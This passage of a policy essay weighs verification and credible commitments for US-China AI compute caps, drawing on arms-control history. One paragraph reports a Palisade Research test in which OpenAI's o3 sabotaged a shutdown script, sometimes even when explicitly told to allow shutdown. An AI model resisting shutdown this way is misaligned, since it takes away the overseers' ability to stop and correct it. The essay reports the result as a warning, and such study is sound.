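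Dodge and Hochberg's first argument is in tension with this recommendation. To keep chips from China, including "the chips already in the wild", American officials would have to know where the chips are and who is using them, which is much the same information a treaty inspector needs. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that export controls are useful even if some chips get through, whereas a few hundred hidden chips could be enough to exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. This is a good reply, but it is much stronger against a very low cap than against detecting a run that needs a million chips.

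The argument about China's position depends mainly on cheating. If both countries obeyed the caps, China would remain behind, but the United States would lose the chance to widen its lead. A government that valued this chance highly enough would be right to refuse them.

Gray's claim is hard to reconcile with the limits on nuclear forces that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted while they were still enemies, although Dodge and Hochberg are right that the Soviet Union often broke its commitments. Gan cites a narrower explanation by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can also endanger a country's security. Their explanation is more persuasive than Gray's because it can explain why some treaties succeed and others don't. Gan's model omits this danger to security, since he counts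 only the resources that monitoring uses.

Dodge and Hochberg say less about what happens if the United States wins the race. They describe an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script for shutting it down in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven. Dodge and Hochberg treat this as a serious warning, though a contrived test doesn't prove that future systems will escape control. Their recommendation to go "as quickly as possible" wouldn't protect Americans from a dangerous American model.

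### How past leaders made promises believable

A government's promise is easier to believe when the government has done something it probably would not have done if it intended to break the promise. Leaders have mostly done this by accepting losses at home or giving up something they could not quickly get back.

Ratification is the most familiar way for a state to show that it will keep a promise. An American president needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty, so success is a sign of broad support. President Clinton signed the ban on nuclear tests, but the Senate rejected it in 1999, which showed other countries that his signature alone couldn't commit the United States. Even ratification doesn't guarantee that a state will stay in a treaty. The United States had ratified the missile-defence treaty that it left in 2002. There is no treaty on compute caps to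 ratify yet, and the next president could easily drop a verbal understanding and a fact sheet.

Some leaders have limited their weapons without waiting for a treaty. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stockpile before the treaty banning them took effect. This didn't stop the Soviet Union's secret programme. An unverified first step worked better in September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw American short-range nuclear weapons from bases around the world. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures about a week later. A first step that involves a real sacrifice can therefore show that one side is serious, but somebody still has to check whether the other side complies.

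Neither the United States nor China has limited its own developers' training. The American government has shown that it can restrain a developer quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and the company withdrew them from public release, as Dodge and Hochberg describe. But the instruction restricted access to finished models and gave China no reason to expect smaller American training runs.

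Destroying assets is harder to reverse. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in front of each other's inspectors. Rebuilding them would have taken years. A government could destroy chips in the same way, but deleting a model proves little because someone may have kept a copy. Neither the United States nor China has offered to scrap chips as part of an agreement, and Trump is pushing for more American data centres.

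A government can also open sites before a treaty is signed. In October 1987, more than five years before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature, the Soviet Union invited foreign diplomats to its chemical weapons site at Shikhany and showed them its munitions. The visit made later inspections easier to imagine, though it couldn't prove that the Soviet Union had declared everything.

Nothing comparable has happened with AI. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They could do this without letting anyone into a data centre.

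Opening a few sites to inspection would probably be the easiest first step. The United States and China could each choose an older data centre, remove anything sensitive, and let the other's engineers test power meters and chip counts. Neither would give up any computing power. They could also learn how to make inspection cheaper, and in Gan's example, halving the cost would extend the agreement by more than a year. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If they agreed there to exchange one such visit, Brazil would have better evidence of their intentions than from another announcement about guardrails.
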